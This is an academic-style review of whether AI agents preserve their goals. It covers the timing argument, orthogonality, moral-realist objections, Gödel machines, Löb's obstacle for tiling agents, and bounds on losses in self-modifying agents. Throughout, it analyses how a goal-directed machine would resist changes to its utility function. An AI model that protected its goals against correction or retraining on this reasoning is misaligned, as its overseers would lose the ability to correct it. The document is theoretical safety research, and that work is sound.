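That reason would also excuse a woman who wants her daughter to inherit her house but doesn't sign her will, even though it and a pen are in front of her. The failure comes after her death, when she has no goals, so like Marian she never fails at a goal she still has. Most people would still say that she failed to take the means to her end. Anyone who uses the timing argument to count Marian as rational, but counts this woman as irrational, needs some other reason to treat losing a goal differently from dying.

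The usual statements of means-rationality also favour the critics. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out the philosopher John Broome's version, the Instrumental Requirement. Suppose that at time *t* you intend an end, and you believe that the end will not come about without a certain means, and that the means will not come about unless you intend it now. Then rationality requires you to intend the means at *t*. When Marian decides about the button, she intends a blue wall, believes that there will be no blue wall unless she presses, and believes that she won't press unless she now intends to. So Broome's rule requires her to intend to press. Because all its clauses refer to a single time, the rule applies whether or not she still has the goal on the second day.

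Broome's rule requires only that Marian's intentions fit together, so she can also comply by ceasing, at that moment, to intend a blue wall. Someone who just stops wanting the wall painted breaks no rule, and to that extent the timing argument seems right. But nobody stops wanting a blue wall in order to get one. A machine with a written utility function has no equivalent of this kind of stopping. Its function changes because its planner picked an action that changes it, because somebody else edited it, or because of a fault. When the planner picks the action, it still uses the old function to score the options.

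### Whose values score the future

The dispute becomes clearer as a choice between two formulas. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, $V_0$ the values the agent has now, and $V_t$ the values it will have at step $t$. The agent can add up

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

The left-hand sum scores every future state by the agent's current values, while the right-hand sum scores each state by the values the agent will have at that time, as the hedonistic agent in the 2016 model does.

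Suppose that only the wall's colour at the end of the second day counts for Marian, and that she scores every colour 0 after losing her goal. One can write her original goal as 1 for a blue wall and 0 for any other, or as 0 for a blue wall and −1 for any other.

| Scoring rule | How the goal is written | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's values | blue 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Today's values | blue 0, otherwise −1 | 0 | −1 |
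| Values held then | blue 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Values held then | blue 0, otherwise −1 | 0 | 0 |

If Marian scores outcomes by her current values, she presses the button whether the goal is written to reward success or penalize failure. Switching between the two subtracts 1 from every outcome, which lowers both options equally. If she scores outcomes by the values she will hold at the time, her choice depends on how the goal is written. When successes earn points, she loses a point by dropping the goal. When only failures count, she loses nothing by dropping it, because she no longer has the goal that would make the unpainted wall a failure. The timing argument relies on this last way of scoring. Neither option leads to failure at a goal the agent still has, so according to the argument, the agent may choose either.

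Southan, Ward and Semler would not accept the right-hand sum as a full statement of their view, since they don't say that an agent gains by switching to an easier goal, as the hedonistic agent expects to. A closer rendering keeps today's values but ignores every step at which the agent no longer has them:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbf{1}[V_t=V_0]\;V_0(s_t)\Big]$$

$\mathbf{1}[V_t=V_0]$ equals 1 while the agent still has its present values and 0 afterwards. In Marian's case this sum gives the same numbers as the last two rows of the table. The numbers would differ if she acquired a new goal overnight, such as keeping the wall white, because this sum leaves out any utility from achieving that goal. But it has the same problem of depending on where zero is set. An agent whose utilities are all negative would do best by dropping its goal at once, and an agent whose utilities are all positive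 would protect its goal, even if both ranked every wall in the same order.

Philosophers can fairly ask why today's Marian should decide how to value tomorrow. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* describes how rational choice theory can model a person who makes a series of choices as a sequence of "timeslices", each with its own preferences, which may play against one another like separate players in a game. On that picture, the timeslice making the current choice has no obvious right to have its own evaluation count above the others'. A machine's designer has to answer the question to write the program, because the planner must call some function to score a predicted future, and the choice of function determines whose values count.

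We can therefore infer little from the timing argument about what such a machine will do. The argument's conclusion, that dropping the goal is not irrational, means only that rationality permits dropping it. A planner picks the action with the highest score, even if rationality permits others. If it scores the future by its present function and predicts fewer clips after a change of goal, it will not make the change. Southan, Ward and Semler address a thesis about rational agents in general, and their argument could succeed even if the paperclip machine keeps its goal because of how it is programmed.

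A short enough horizon does produce something like the behaviour they have in mind. Suppose an agent makes 10 clips per step and can permanently protect its goal now by giving up one clip. If it doesn't, it will lose the goal and make no clips from the next step on. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the later clips are worth $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ clips now, which is more than 1 whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/11 (about 0.09). At $\gamma=0.9$ they are worth 90 clips, so the agent protects its goal. At $\gamma=0.05$ they are worth about half a clip, so it lets the goal go. At $\gamma=0$ the agent considers only the present step, so it won't give up any clips to protect its goal and is indifferent if protection is free. So a planner has to be extremely short-sighted before it stops protecting its goal, and a planner that short-sighted could hardly run a factory.

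### What random desires would favour

Gallow approaches the question by studying an agent with random desires, whom he calls Sia, rather than by asking what any rule of rationality demands. For any two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other. When Sia has no later choices to make, her desires are equally likely to favour either act. A leaning towards keeping her desires appears only when she will have to choose again.

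In his example, Sia first decides whether to keep or change her desires, then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will prefer *a*. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. If she now prefers *a*, changing makes no difference, because she gets *a* either way. If she now prefers *b*, changing would lead her to choose *a* instead. So she has nothing to gain by changing her desires, and she may end up with the prize she now likes less.

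Gallow then allows that Sia might care about the change itself, so that getting *a* with new desires differs in value from getting *a* with old ones. Changing her desires gets her *a* with new desires, while keeping them gets her the better of *a* and *b* with old desires. She changes only if the first outcome is better than both of the others, so she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the values of the three outcomes come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and the probability of keeping is two in three. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven.

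In this calculation, Sia leans toward protecting her present desires because keeping them means she will make a later choice in the way she now prefers. The same mechanism makes her more likely to take options that leave more choices open. If she has no choices left to make, she has no reason of this kind to protect her desires.

A machine whose function only counts paperclips fits the simpler version of the example, because the function doesn't mention which function the machine has. In a decision of that form, the machine never does better by changing its function than by keeping it. Gallow doesn't claim that most decisions have this form. He has a natural way to spread probabilities over desires but not over the decisions an agent might face, so he concludes only that preservation is more likely than change "in a great many decisions". His two-button case remains an exception.

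All of this relies on expected utility to measure how well an act serves a goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs some account of what it is to "promote" a goal. A written utility function provides one, since an act promotes the goal to the extent that it raises expected utility. If an agent's goal is a loose intention without a numerical measure, there may be no definite answer to how much a change of goal would set the agent back.

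### Whether a reflective agent would find its goal worthless

The other challenge comes from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that the standard case for catastrophic risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) sets out their argument in order to answer it. In their view, a superintelligence that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which covers every ability that people have. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes ethical reasoning, so a superintelligence should be better at it than we are, work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and change its goal.

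Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk imagine such a machine realising that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't imagine it realising that killing people is bad, other things being equal, or that it is better to keep a promise. Müller and Cannon see no reason why the machine should be limited to the first kind of realisation. A more ambitious version of the argument rests on the claim that instrumental reasoning is just one part of reasoning. On this view, a very intelligent machine that reasoned well about everything except what is worth doing would be as odd as one that reasoned well about everything except black holes.

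Two other philosophers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), starts from the difficulty of programming a complex goal. He argues that if a superintelligence must learn its final goal, it must in effect reason about its goals, and it will see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning could therefore turn out to be ethical without anyone arranging for that. Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), objects to the assumption that an artificial agent's final goal is fixed. He argues that a general AI may well modify it as its understanding of the world develops, for example if new physics made the goal's terms meaningless.

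### The orthogonality reply

The usual answer to arguments that rationality or reflection could lead an agent to drop its goal is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from this that a highly intelligent machine need not realise that making paperclips or computing digits of π is dumb. It also connects the thesis to David Hume's claim that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them.

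Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to look up, can't act intelligently. So he defends a restricted version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

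Armstrong argues that anyone who denies even this must say that, for some goal, no efficient algorithm could pursue it in the real world. They must then accept that a human society with a million years, enormous resources and every motive to succeed would still fail to build one. He imagines a powerful and truthful being who offers great rewards for such a design, threatens to destroy everyone if there is none, and promises never to run it. It is hard to see what would stop engineers from producing the design under those conditions. Armstrong considers the thesis trivially true for a machine that receives its utility function as part of its program, because one can replace the function. He finds it harder to establish for neural networks, evolved algorithms and people, which have no separate utility function.

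But the thesis implies less about stability than people sometimes suppose. Armstrong argues only that agents with the various combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, and explicitly declines to argue that the two can vary freely over time in a single agent. Miller and colleagues likewise find Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary" ambiguous, and separate a strong from a weak reading. A critic could therefore accept that an engineer might build a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but hold that it would soon drop its goal on reflection. Some of Armstrong's examples show that intelligence can accompany any goal, but not that the goal would survive scrutiny. AIXI is extremely capable with any reward signal, but it can't represent itself, so it never examines its goal. The same is true of his imaginary supercomputer that sits outside the universe and calculates the universe's future.

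A second argument is needed for that, and Häggström provides it. If something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it has to judge by the only standard it has, which is the number of paperclips. So it will nearly always keep its goal, for the same reason as the machine that considered thumbtacks. The realistic agent in the 2016 theorem is a better example of this than AIXI, because it can consider changes to its own utility function.

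In his reply, Häggström also explains what the Go machine would not come to realise, by distinguishing being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any claim that we can, but more intelligence makes a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to accept. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then "killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal" is false for the Go machine. Killing everyone has exactly zero utility when the number of wins is held fixed, so the machine's good reasoning leads it to reject the claim.

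The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't look beyond its narrow view and judge its goal by some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, its goal had never been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". As a general defence this is too easy, because any change of goal could count as proof that the goal had been different all along. The argument is stronger when the goal is explicitly written down. If the written function counts clips, and the machine switches to ecosystems while predicting that it will make fewer clips, something other than that function determined the choice, and an engineer could look for it.

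Häggström accepts that reflection can sometimes lead an agent to change its goal. In one of his examples, a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Obeying would yield more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. This is another case in which other agents respond to the goal they see. The result also depends on the machine's decision theory. Häggström notes that the two classical theories recommend giving in, but that functional decision theory, a newer and disputed rival, seems not to, since part of its appeal is that it protects an agent against this kind of blackmail.

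An agent with a hard-coded objective could revise its goal on reflection and then fail to act on the new one, because the written function and the behaviour are different parts of the machine. It could edit the function while a stored routine kept feeding wire to the paperclip press. He dismisses this idea rather quickly, on the grounds that an AI's goal just is what it acts towards, so the description makes no sense.

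### If there are moral facts

The reply assumes that "better" can only mean "better by the agent's goal". Moral realists disagree, holding that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, and a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them. Häggström treats this as a serious and unresolved objection to his own reasoning, although he thinks the case for AI risk survives it.

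One could define "negative utility" without mentioning the machine's goal, for instance as the number of violations of the Ten Commandments, or as a fall in the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The Go machine could then accept that killing everyone has negative utility. But in a model-based agent, this belief becomes part of the world model. It changes what the machine predicts, including what people will say and do about morality, but the planner still ranks the predicted futures by wins at Go. A moral fact would affect the ranking only if it affected the number of wins or if the utility function mentioned it.

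To get from moral facts to a change of goal, the critic needs a further premise, moral internalism. This is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby motivated, at least to some extent, not to do it. If that is true, it probably limits which judgements count as moral. An internalist could say that the Go machine has only learned which sentences about ethics are true, and has never made a moral judgement of its own. That may be fair, but it doesn't give the planner a new way to score plans.

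Totschnig's argument runs into a similar difficulty. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to him, observes that he seems at first to use "goal" and "utility function" interchangeably. The two differ on the point he is interested in. Someone who has the goal of serving humanity must keep working out what that involves, and may come to understand it quite differently after years of experience. In a machine that plans with a utility function, growing understanding can change the predicted outcomes, and it can leave the function with terms that no longer match anything in the machine's picture of the world, but it doesn't lead the machine to reconsider the function. The reply also gives a strong form of the usual argument for finality, claiming that an intelligent enough maximiser would never choose an action that it expects to alter its function. The Kebnekaise example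 shows that "never" is too strong.

Petersen's argument better suits a machine whose designers write "do what people would want on reflection" and leave it to find out what that is. This machine does reason about its goals, and it judges them by the evidence about people. Its view of what to pursue can change a great deal as it learns, but the written criterion stays the same and only the machine's belief about what satisfies it changes. Petersen's further step, from one's own goals to other people's, seems to need an agent that gives weight to the goals its later selves will have. Someone who already defers to a future self with different values may wonder why she shouldn't defer to a neighbour. A planner that scores the whole future by its present function gives no weight to its future self's different goals, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

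### Human psychology on both sides

Each side accuses the other of picturing the machine as a person. Müller and Cannon expect a reflective machine to drop its goal, and they seem to base this on how reflective people behave. In Häggström's explanation, people change goals because they lack a clear view of their final goals, if they have any, so they try out various aims until one feels right, and other people can easily influence them along the way. The paperclip machine has no such uncertainty, and its fixed goal need not mean it is unintelligent.

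Häggström himself describes the machine in human terms. He calls it steadfast, says it knows what it wants and refuses distraction, and offers as its nearest human comparison a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. When he considers how often a superintelligence would examine its final goals, he extrapolates from the fact that people do so more than other animals, and he admits that this is anthropomorphic. The vocabulary used throughout the debate encourages such thinking. *Instrumental succession* notes that some writers objected to Omohundro's "drive", "want" and "try" because the words imply desire and motivation. Gallow raises the more basic question of why a machine that plays chess and directs air traffic should have desires at all, although he sets it aside.

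For a machine with a written objective, the charge of anthropomorphism applies more to the critics than to the defenders. The criterion argument works without any psychological words. The planner calls a function, the function returns a lower number for futures in which the machine has swapped its goal, and the planner picks something else. The critics' argument does depend on psychological words, because it requires a faculty that can find a goal worthless and act on that finding. The machine consists of a world model, a utility function and a search, so it has no such faculty unless somebody adds one. Armstrong asks whether anyone expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, and making the missile better at planning doesn't obviously change the answer.

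Some agents, including people and ordinarily neural networks, have no separate utility function for an engineer to inspect. They may hold their aims as intentions, with nothing fixed behind them that would make a change count as a loss, and in that case the timing argument describes them fairly well. A network trained on enormous amounts of human writing may also have picked up the human practice of questioning one's aims, which would make an analogy with human reflection at least some evidence about what it will do. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) calls the standard theory tentative and lists the messiness of human motivation among the challenges to it, alongside self-referential goals, moral realism and a challenge from physics. That description is about right for agents in general, but the theory's prediction is much firmer for a far-sighted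 planner with its goal in a file, provided that the planner reasons as well as the proofs assume.

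## Self-modification by agents that reason imperfectly

The 2016 theorem on goal preservation assumes a perfect optimiser, which no real machine is. A real machine has to judge its successors, including later versions of itself, with limited computing time and a limited set of axioms. If it accepts only rewrites that it can prove beneficial, it keeps its goal but may hardly ever improve. Small errors in choosing successors become a risk if it accepts rewrites that merely look good enough, and in the worst case they can lead to the loss of almost all value as measured by its original goal.

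### A machine that waits for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that takes the cautious course. One part of its initial program deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the designer's knowledge of the environment, and the utility function, such as the expected sum of future rewards.

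The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, and *switchbit* is a bit that determines whether the candidate rewrite runs at time $t_1$. The statement means that the machine expects more utility if the rewrite runs than if it doesn't. The machine can set the bit to 1 only if it proves this statement. The rewrite may then replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

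Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine won't accept a small improvement and miss a larger one. Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Proving that switching beats waiting therefore also proves that it isn't worth holding out for something better. Some of these proofs should be easy. For example, the machine needn't calculate the expected utility of either option to show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time it takes to install the change.

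Both sides of the inequality use the Gödel machine's current utility function, so the machine protects its goal in the same way as the realistic agent in the 2016 model.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem. He doesn't see this as a problem because, if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, since engineers routinely improve programs by relying on tests rather than proofs.

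### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

An agent that relies on proofs can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, but it needs this assurance when it designs a successor. It usually builds a successor to find plans it can't find itself, so it can't check those plans in advance. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside the world it reasons about must also rely on models small enough to fit in that world. The agent therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as the fact that the successor acts only on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff use the name "Vingean principle", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the requirement to trust a successor without predicting what it will do.

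A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules out the most natural general justification. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes elementary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$".

$$\text{If } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove that a statement is true if provable only when it can already prove the statement itself. No consistent system of this kind therefore contains the general principle that whatever it proves is true, although the principle would be natural in a reliable system. The principle would cover the statement $0=1$, so a system that contained it would prove $0=1$.

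The proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, and reason inside $T$. If $\psi$ is provable, then so is the equivalent sentence $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$. It is also provable that $\psi$ is provable, so $\varphi$ is provable, and by the supposition $\varphi$ is true. This establishes "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore also proves $\Box\psi$ and $\varphi$.

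Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in a 2013 draft paper, which they announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent is one whose decision procedure approves of building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action achieves its goal $G$, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. It knows that the successor will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves $b\rightarrow G$. To conclude that $b$ would really achieve $G$, it needs

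$$\Box(b\rightarrow G)\rightarrow(b\rightarrow G)$$

for every action that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions where it already proves $b\rightarrow G$. So the agent can approve only plans that it could have approved directly, which defeats the purpose of a successor. This is the Löbian obstacle.

A toy problem in *Working through a small tiling result* shows that the obstacle applies even to an exact copy. People ask a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The designers want every program in the line of succession to take the chocolate, so they call a program good if every chain of accepted successors starting with it contains only programs that take the chocolate. Their program, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts a successor $Y$ if $T$ proves that $Y$ is good.

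To accept a copy of itself, Bot needs a proof that Bot is good. This requires a proof that every program Bot would accept is good:

$$\Box\,good(Y)\rightarrow good(Y)\quad\text{for every program } Y$$

Some programs refuse chocolate, and $T$ can prove that they aren't good. For these programs, the formula means that if $T$ proves a falsehood, the falsehood is true. If $T$ proved that Bot is good, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove a falsehood. So if $T$ is consistent, it can't prove that Bot is good, and Bot turns down its own copy.

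The successor can be the same machine after it rewrites its own code. Before the rewrite, the machine needs assurance that the later version will prove only true statements. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine can't affirm this even of its current version, which does the checking.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to let each agent trust only successors that reason from fewer axioms. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same principle for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$. But an agent that starts at $T_{100}$ can have only a hundred generations of successors, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

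*Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed minimum of deductive power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the puzzles only partly solved. Another remedy in *Paradoxes of rational agency* is to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. Preventing the machine from changing its proof checker reduces the problem, but also prevents it from improving the checker.

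One can also change what the agent has to prove. In the chocolate problem, *Working through a small tiling result* redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in this same sense. When Bot asks whether it is good under the new definition, the formula it must prove becomes

$$\Box\,good'(Y)\rightarrow\Box\,good'(Y)$$

which is trivially true, so Bot accepts its copy. It has proved that every successor will come with a proof of safety, but it hasn't proved that every successor will be safe. Someone outside who trusts $T$ can take that last step, while Bot can't. The new Bot also rejects a harmless program that accepts successors after proving that a proof of their goodness exists. The post calls the method "quite brittle" and notes that the idea was already thirteen years old.

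*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning instead. Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions about what an agent believes: it believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes that it believes them, and it believes everything its logic can prove. Economists and computer scientists model agents with several standard logics of knowledge and belief that make these assumptions. These logics become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the three assumptions, so its agents fall short of the standard ideal of a reasoner.

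An agent that reasons with probabilities might not need a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and others, which no computer could feasibly run, lets a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The system can be right about these probabilities to within any margin, however small, but it can't be certain of their exact values.

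Probabilities also create a new problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open. Unlike a proven theorem, a probable claim can become less probable as an agent learns more. A parent that approves a successor because it is 99% confident in a plan can't assume that the successor will still be confident in that plan after seeing new evidence, or that the parent would agree with the successor's revised opinion.

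Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, comes closest to describing a reasoner that learns and still trusts itself. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities as it computes. The traditional test of coherent beliefs is that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the believer would accept and be sure to lose. Demski and colleagues explain that this test is too strict for a reasoner that hasn't finished thinking, because a bookmaker who already knows every logical consequence could always win. Logical induction requires only that the bookmaker can't do it easily. One result is a form of self-trust. If the inductor learns that its future self assigns probability $p$ to a claim, its own probability for the claim tends towards $p$.

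However, this self-trust holds only in the limit. The inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the theory doesn't exclude a finite amount of serious error. An agent estimating the digits of π may be able to tolerate that, but a self-modifying agent could make one disastrous rewrite early on and never reach the stage where the self-trust holds.

### Recent work on tiling

Demski and colleagues tried to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, without requiring a proof for every action. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The agents they study follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation.

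If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, it is easy to show that self-modification never brings a gain. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same behaviour without it. But this agent works out every response in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made.

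An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, and it can have reason to rewrite itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone offers an agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then offers the buttons again, telling it that this is the second time. Pressing green both times pays \$10, pressing red both times pays \$5, and anything else pays nothing. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self will press red. Red is worth \$4 to it and green only \$2, so it presses red. If it could rewrite its other response to green, pressing green would be worth \$10. This rewrite would change how the agent chooses but leave its utility function the same.

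Their main theorem says that, under five assumptions, an agent of this second kind never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The assumptions exclude coordination failures like the one with the buttons. Each self-modification can change only one response and can't set off another, restrictions that Demski and colleagues call "obviously severe". The agent must also know or overestimate the value of its best future choice without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem rules out only a strict preference, so an agent that is indifferent to a self-modification might still make it.

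Abram Demski has since relaxed one of these idealisations in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *understanding trust project update* (January 2026). The earlier work treated self-modifications as a special class of actions whose effects are certain. In the new paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile on the site of the research training programme MATS, he is now using two logical inductors, one for the progress of human science and philosophy and one for the progress of AI, to study when one should trust the other.

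None of this is a tiling theorem for an agent that anyone could build. Demski and colleagues conjecture that adding further conditions to logical induction would yield a more realistic theorem, though one "still woefully unrealistic".

### Standing still or drifting

Failing to prove that a rewrite is safe doesn't by itself change an agent's goal, but it can stop the agent from improving or even from running. Without a proof, the Gödel machine keeps running its present program. An agent that needs fresh approval for every successor may be unable to approve even an unchanged copy of itself. If it can't, and it must renew that approval each time it restarts, it stops working altogether.

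An agent that maximises expected utility does not keep its present program by default. It scores keeping the program as one option among others, and if it expects its later self to choose badly, it has a reason to change that self. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with tiling research, accordingly identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. Whether the agent's changes to itself serve its original goal depends on how good its judgement is.

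To avoid the standstill, a designer may replace proof with a more permissive check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such check can be perfect: no program can always finish, approve every update that is a real improvement, and reject all others. The proof constructs an update that runs the checker on its own code, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way.

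Moser and colleagues show that weakening the requirements doesn't help much. A program that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one fails for a similar reason. So does a randomized checker that is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. The Gödel machine satisfies the first of the two demands, assuming that its axioms are true, but it misses improvements as a result.

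Guarantees become possible again if the checker runs each of a finite number of proposals for a limited time and scores only what happens in that time. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which each one raises this limited score while lowering the true score. For example, a paperclip agent that tests updates on one simulated day could accept a long series of updates that each produce ten more clips that day by wearing the machines out a month sooner. Every update passes the test, but this more permissive check lets the agent drift until its factory is ruined.

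*Tiling Agents* gives a related reason for wanting something like proof. A statistical test has some chance of error each time an agent uses it, and these chances accumulate. If each rewrite that passes the test has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that a thousand such rewrites are all safe is about 37%. Proofs that rest on true axioms don't accumulate errors this way.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the opposing case that a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because it must start from assumed probabilities and these are arbitrary. The objection is sound for claims such as "this rewrite will produce more paperclips", which depend on wire supplies and worn machinery. It has much less force against the claim that a faster planner gives the same output as the old one for every input, because that claim is about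 code. Yudkowsky has such rewrites in mind when he says that early self-modification would take place in the highly deterministic setting of a computer chip.

### When small errors compound

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates how much an agent could lose if it doesn't wait for proofs and chooses slightly imperfectly. It uses the 2016 model, in which an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ can earn at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The imperfect agent, an *ε-optimiser*, makes a choice whose expected total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

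They then ask how the agent is doing at some later step $t$, after it has had many chances to modify itself. They compare the utility that its current policy will earn from that step on with what its original policy would earn from the same point. The expected loss is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

To prove the bound, let $\delta$ be the agent's loss from step $t$ onwards. Discounting reduces this loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent's choice at step 1 loses at most $\varepsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the first term. The second term holds because the agent can't lose more than the total it could earn. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the earlier result for perfect optimisers.

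Tětek and colleagues compare this agent with perfect optimisers that have slightly wrong knowledge. One has a utility function that is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, and another has beliefs about the next observation that are off by up to $\varepsilon$. Their losses are at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

respectively. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible losses, out of a maximum of 10, are as follows.

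| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact with an example that also explains the first row. In a paperclip version of it, an agent can make a clip at each step or do nothing, and a clip is worth 1. For the first 66 steps, each policy makes a clip and installs the next policy. The policies for step 67 and every later step do nothing. From step 67 onwards, this loses all 10 units of utility. But at step 1 the loss counts as $0.9^{66}\times 10$, or about 0.0096, which is less than the agent's tolerance of 0.01. An agent that is nearly perfect by its own reckoning can therefore start this chain of policies.

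The later policies in this chain are worse than ε-optimisers. By step 23, the loss from following the chain is about 0.10, ten times the original tolerance. If every successor also stayed within 0.01 of the best by its own reckoning, the loss at any step could not exceed 0.01. The first agent has very little reason to ensure this because it gives so little weight to what happens that far ahead.

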